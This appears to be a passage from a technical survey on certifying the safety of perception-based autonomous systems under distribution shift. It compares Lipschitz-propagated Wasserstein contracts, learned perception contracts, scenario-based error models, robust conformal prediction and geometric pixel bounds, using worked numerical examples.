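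Suppose the error again shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step, the typical noise has size 0.05, and the starting error has size 0.1. A ball learned at step 39 then has to grow by only 0.01, under the formula, to cover every later step. Because a finite number of learned balls covers an infinite horizon, the statistical confidence does not fall as the plan gets longer.

The planner certifies that the robot avoids obstacles with at least a required probability at each time step, and it certifies the probability of reaching the goal at the end. These guarantees hold with a stated confidence if the recorded trajectories come from the same noise distribution as deployment. The collision guarantee applies to each step separately, so a 1% risk per step could add up to 90% over 90 steps.

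*Learn-To-Propagate* handles nonlinear systems by multiplying the radius by a Lipschitz constant at each step. Its hardest test is a neural-network model of a tractor with a trailer. LipSDP certifies a constant of 1.21 for this model, and plans take about 90 steps. Without relearning the ambiguity ball, the radius would grow by a factor of 1.21⁹⁰, or about 28 million. The planner relearned the ball about ten times per plan, so the radius grew by a factor of only about 5.6 over the nine or so steps between relearnings.

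Relearning took little computation, and planning for the tractor took 56 seconds on average. Data is the main burden, because each simulated trajectory needs a fresh starting state and a fresh noise sample for every step. ε-RandUP-RRT, a rival planner without a certified guarantee in these tests, solved none of the 20 tractor trials within its two-minute limit. It also failed on a system that switches between five modes, although it solved at least 80% of the trials on the other three benchmarks.

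The certificate from *Learn-To-Propagate* covers the collision probability at each step and the probability of reaching the target, with 99.99% confidence over the data. In 5,000 simulated runs of the plans, none collided and all reached the target.

*DiSKO* (Moustroufis and Tsiotras, 2026) instead handles nonlinear systems by fitting a linear model in a learned feature space and using ambiguity sets to cover the model's errors.

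A plan from *Learn-To-Propagate* is a fixed sequence of actions, so no camera image influences the motion after the start. If a camera were in the loop, the ambiguity set would also have to be propagated through the camera and the perception network. The planner would need a Lipschitz bound for the whole loop and samples of the lighting, weather and other conditions that affect the images in deployment.

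## Other ways to bound the perception module

Engineers rarely have a useful Lipschitz bound for a whole loop that includes a camera. A more modular approach is to state a guarantee for the perception module and check the rest of the system against it. The propagation inequality gives one such guarantee. Other methods derive one from measured errors or a model of the scene, without multiplying by a Lipschitz constant.

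### The propagated bound as a contract

A contract pairs an assumption about a module's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. Let P and Q be the tested and deployed distributions of image–offset pairs, and let e be the function that gives the network's error on a pair. The contract is

if W_p(Q, P) ≤ r, then W_p(e#Q, e#P) ≤ ρ.

In the running example with L = 0.2 and the weighted distance between pairs, r is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1 m.

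Two contracts compose if the first module's guaranteed ball lies inside the second module's assumed ball. Suppose the network's estimates lie within ρ of f#P, and the planner's contract assumes estimates within r₂ of a distribution C. By the triangle inequality, the contracts compose if

W_p(f#P, C) + ρ ≤ r₂.

For example, engineers may have tested the planner on another car's estimates, whose distribution is 0.04 m from f#P. With ρ = 0.1 m, r₂ must be at least 0.14 m, so a planner with Lipschitz constant 2 has an output radius of at least 0.28 m. If they test the planner on the network's own test estimates instead, the centres match and the output radius falls to 0.2 m.

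The two balls also need the same norm, units and order, unless the engineer converts one to the other. Some conversions enlarge the radius, like the earlier one from W_1 to W_2, and others don't. For example, a Euclidean guarantee on four outputs satisfies a maximum-norm assumption of the same radius, but converting a maximum-norm guarantee to a Euclidean one doubles the radius.

It is easier to miss when a ball bounds the wrong quantity. The planner receives estimates, so a ball around the distribution of errors is not enough to check its assumption. A ball around the joint distribution of estimates and true offsets bounds both the estimates and the errors. Dropping the true offset gives the estimate, and subtracting it gives the error. Neither result changes by more than the sum of the changes in the estimate and the true offset. With the same weighting as before, the joint ball also has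 radius 0.1 m.

In a control loop, the contract's guarantee for one frame must satisfy its assumption for the next. With a loop gain of Γ and w added to the radius each frame, the same radius r can be assumed in every frame if Γ × r + w ≤ r. When Γ is below 1, the smallest such radius is w/(1 − Γ), the limit from the previous section.

Watson and colleagues use a similar rule for consecutive periods of operation. Each period has a precondition on the distribution of starting states and a postcondition on the distribution of final states, given that no failure has occurred. Two periods compose if the first postcondition implies the second precondition. Their failure bounds ε and ε′ then combine to 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

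### Perception contracts learned from data

In the verification literature, a perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of possible estimates. It must meet two conditions. Conformance means the actual estimate lies in M(x) for every state and environment under consideration. Correctness means the system stays safe whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives. Together, these conditions imply that the actual system is safe, however complicated its network is.

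*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) learns M from simulated images with known true states. Regression predicts the typical estimate for each state, and quantile regression finds a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates. A reachability tool then computes every state the aircraft could reach if the estimates took any values in these sets. If some of those states violate the safety requirement, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes the environments with the largest errors, and learns a new contract.

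The method was tested on a vision-based landing system and a racing drone. The landing system uses a neural network to find key points on the runway and calculates the aircraft's position from them, starting 2.3 km from touchdown.

| | Auto-landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, sun angle | fog, ambient light |
| Required conformance | 90% | 70% |
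| Conformance on the training samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs inside the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The landing contract took 40,000 samples. The algorithm also found a failure that an engineer might not have expected, in which glare hid the key points when ambient light was nearly normal and the sun was at certain angles.

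The safety proof requires 100% conformance, which neither contract reached. At 98.6%, about 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates in each landing fall outside the contract, and one of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set, although it stayed safe. The statistical bound on conformance also has a gap, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a contract chosen before sampling, while the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. Checking the contract on a second set of samples would fix this.

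Distribution shift is a more basic limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment. Their contract covers the lighting ranges they sampled, but it gives no bound for rain or a dirty lens, even if the resulting images are close to the sampled ones.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, invert perception contracts while the car is driving. For each estimate, a Bayesian neural network generates a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller acts on the riskiest of these, for example the one closest to the vehicle ahead. The training data were 5,000 pairs of states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather settings.

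Miao and colleagues tested 54 cruise-control scenarios, of which 45 were unsafe without the correction. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and those runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. They trace the other 12 failures to true states that lay outside the generated sets. On held-out data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one steering controller but only 6 of 15 with another.

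Another way to handle imperfect conformance is to allow a stated failure probability for the whole trajectory. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space into regions and use conformal prediction to bound the perception error in each. This helps when errors depend on the state, for example because images blur at high speed. They then use the bounds in a reachability calculation.

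Bounding each time step separately would require more data than bounding the whole trajectory at once. Dividing a total failure probability of 5% over 90 steps would allow only 0.056% per step, so a finite bound would need at least 1,799 calibration trajectories, compared with at least 19 for a single bound on the whole trajectory. In tests on Mountain Car with camera images and on a small racing car with LiDAR, the region-based bounds gave much smaller reachable sets than time-varying bounds. Geng and colleagues assume that deployment trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories.

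### Error rates for each condition

A perception contract treats every estimate in its set as equally possible, whereas the scenario-based method of Watson and colleagues accounts for how often each estimate occurs. For each condition and true state, they count the network's estimates and use the share of each as a transition probability in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

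The method needs labelled data for every combination of state and condition. For a simulated racing car with LiDAR, Watson and colleagues generated 1,000 test observations for each state on each kind of track segment. When the car started centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, the worst-case failure probability was 0.069 for a circuit of four right turns and 0.338 for a circuit of four left turns.

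For TaxiNet, the failure probability was up to 0.323 when going from bright to dark and up to 0.368 when going from dark to bright. When the order of conditions is unknown, the composition rule bounds the failure probability for any sequence of k bright or dark periods of 20 steps by 1 − 0.694^k, which is 0.31 for one period, 0.52 for two and 0.84 for five. This bound holds only if the starting distribution keeps the failure probability of the first period at or below 0.306 in either light. Starting centred and straight with probability 0.9 is not enough, since the failure probability over two dark periods can then reach 0.551, above the 0.52 bound.

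These figures are estimates of the system's failure probability, which engineers often need more than a bound on average error. But the method treats the measured frequencies as exact. It also draws a new error in every frame, so a raindrop that biases the network's estimates for several seconds violates the model. The method covers only the listed conditions. Dusk images are not a mixture of bright and dark ones, so the network could do worse at dusk than in either condition. Watson and colleagues leave continuous shifts to future work.

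The counts can also depend on how engineers collect the data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates how often an object detector recognises a stationary car at each distance. Its 181,000 observations come from 500 simulated approaches at 6 m/s. Of 500 separate tests of an emergency-braking system, all starting at 20 m/s, 330 ended in a crash, which puts the crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. Using the detection rates from the slow approaches to predict these crashes assumes that speed does not affect detection.

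### Conformal bounds with an allowance for shift

Robust conformal prediction explicitly allows for conditions that differ from the calibration data. Ordinary conformal prediction sorts K calibration errors and takes roughly the (1 − δ) quantile as a bound that a new error exceeds with probability at most δ. The robust version takes a higher quantile, at a level of about 1 − δ + ε if the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most ε.

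*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies this to whole trajectories. The method needs no Lipschitz constant because passing two distributions through the same function never increases the total variation distance between them. A bound ε on that distance for the inputs therefore also holds for the errors, however many modules lie between the inputs and the errors.

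In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give an example with a network that predicts the trajectory of a simulated F-16, rather than one that processes camera images. The calibration flights start at an average altitude of 1,000 ft and speed of 650 ft/s, and the test flights at 998 ft and 651 ft/s, with the same spread. From samples, Lindemann and colleagues estimate the total variation distance between the two distributions as 0.129. The exact value is 0.112, so the estimate overstates the shift, which is the safe direction.

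With an allowed failure probability of 20% and 700 calibration flights, the ordinary bound is the 561st smallest error and the robust bound is the 652nd. Over 500 repetitions, the ordinary bound covered fewer than the required 80% of test flights, while the robust bound covered more. Sampling adds little uncertainty to the coverage when the calibration set is larger. According to *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), the variance of the coverage with 10,000 calibration points is at most 0.000025, so the standard deviation is at most 0.005.

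The robust bound is finite only if the total variation distance ε is smaller than the failure target δ. With a shift of 0.129, the F-16 example could not support a failure target of 5%, and a target of 1 in 10,000 requires a distance below 0.0001. Even slightly brightening an image can bring the distance close to 1, which makes the bound infinite.

Measuring the shift between prediction errors instead can give a smaller ε. In a simulated robot-arm test, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* moves the range of starting positions by 0.01 in two coordinates. The total variation distance between the starting distributions is 0.0975, but the estimated distance between the prediction-error distributions is 0.051. However, this estimate used 800 trajectories with known outcomes from each distribution. An engineer with that much labelled deployment data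 could calibrate on it directly.

The Lévy–Prokhorov version described earlier can handle small changes to every image, but it needs a Lipschitz constant again.

### Pixel bounds for known geometric changes

Some image changes are large in pixel distance but simple to describe. In the earlier lane-marking example, a one-pixel sideways shift moves the image by 11.3. With L = 0.2, the Lipschitz bound allows the estimate to change by up to 2.3 m, although the true offset changes by only 0.057 m.

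Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid this by bounding the image as a function of the system's state. They split the scene into objects, each with its own movement, such as the rotation of one link of an arm. For each pixel, they compute upper and lower bounds that are linear in the movement. They then combine the objects into a full image, pass the bounds through the control network and the equations of motion, and repeat for the next time step.

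Linear bounds preserve the relations between pixels. Suppose a white marking three pixels wide moves right by s pixels, with s between 0 and 1. Its left column darkens from 1 to 1 − s, and the column just beyond its right edge brightens from 0 to s, so the total brightness stays the same. If we let these two columns vary independently from 0 to 1, both could be white or both black, so the bounds would include images with a marking four or two pixels wide.

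Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum and controlling two linked arms. The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the image for one time step took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart and 26.2 for the linked arms. The computed sets were informative for several steps, but the gap between them and the sampled states grew with time. The gap also tended to be larger for higher-resolution images, possibly because each resolution had its own controller.

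The guarantee holds for every state in the starting range, with no failure probability. It requires equations of motion and a scene made up of known objects, but no test images from deployment. An unmodelled shadow or an unfamiliar vehicle can invalidate it, and Estornell and colleagues note that real-world use would require further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality. A Lipschitz bound could cover a small gap. If real images differ from modelled ones by at most 0.1, the estimates of a network with L = 0.2 need an extra allowance of 0.02 m.

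### Choosing a method

The Lipschitz contract is the better choice when new images may come from unsampled conditions, such as a slight drift in exposure or a new compression setting, but an engineer can justify a small limit on how far their distribution shifts. The contract covers every distribution in the Wasserstein ball, which testing under known conditions cannot do. However, it requires the network to have a small proven Lipschitz constant, and low failure probabilities also require a high Wasserstein order.

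If engineers can sample the intended conditions thoroughly, measured errors will usually give a much tighter bound. Perception contracts suit systems with a good model of the vehicle, especially when engineers must also decide which conditions to exclude from operation. Scenario-based models are preferable when there are only a few distinct conditions and the requirement is a failure probability for a whole journey.

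Robust conformal prediction works best when most of the distribution stays the same and a small share changes completely. If 1% of trips involve an unfamiliar situation and the other 99% follow the tested distribution, ε is at most 0.01, however strange the unfamiliar trips are. That bound is useful for a failure target of 5%, but not for one of 1 in 10,000. Pixel bounds are the natural choice for a fixed camera pointed at known machinery, where the main uncertainty is the position of the machinery's parts.

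For a road vehicle, combining measurements with a Lipschitz bound may work better than any single method. An engineer can measure errors separately at noon, at dusk and in rain, and put a Wasserstein ball around each set of test results. If the distribution for each condition shifts by at most r, any mixture of the shifted distributions lies within r of the mixture of test sets with the same weights. The measurements then account for the large known changes between conditions, and the Lipschitz bound has to cover only the smaller differences within each condition.
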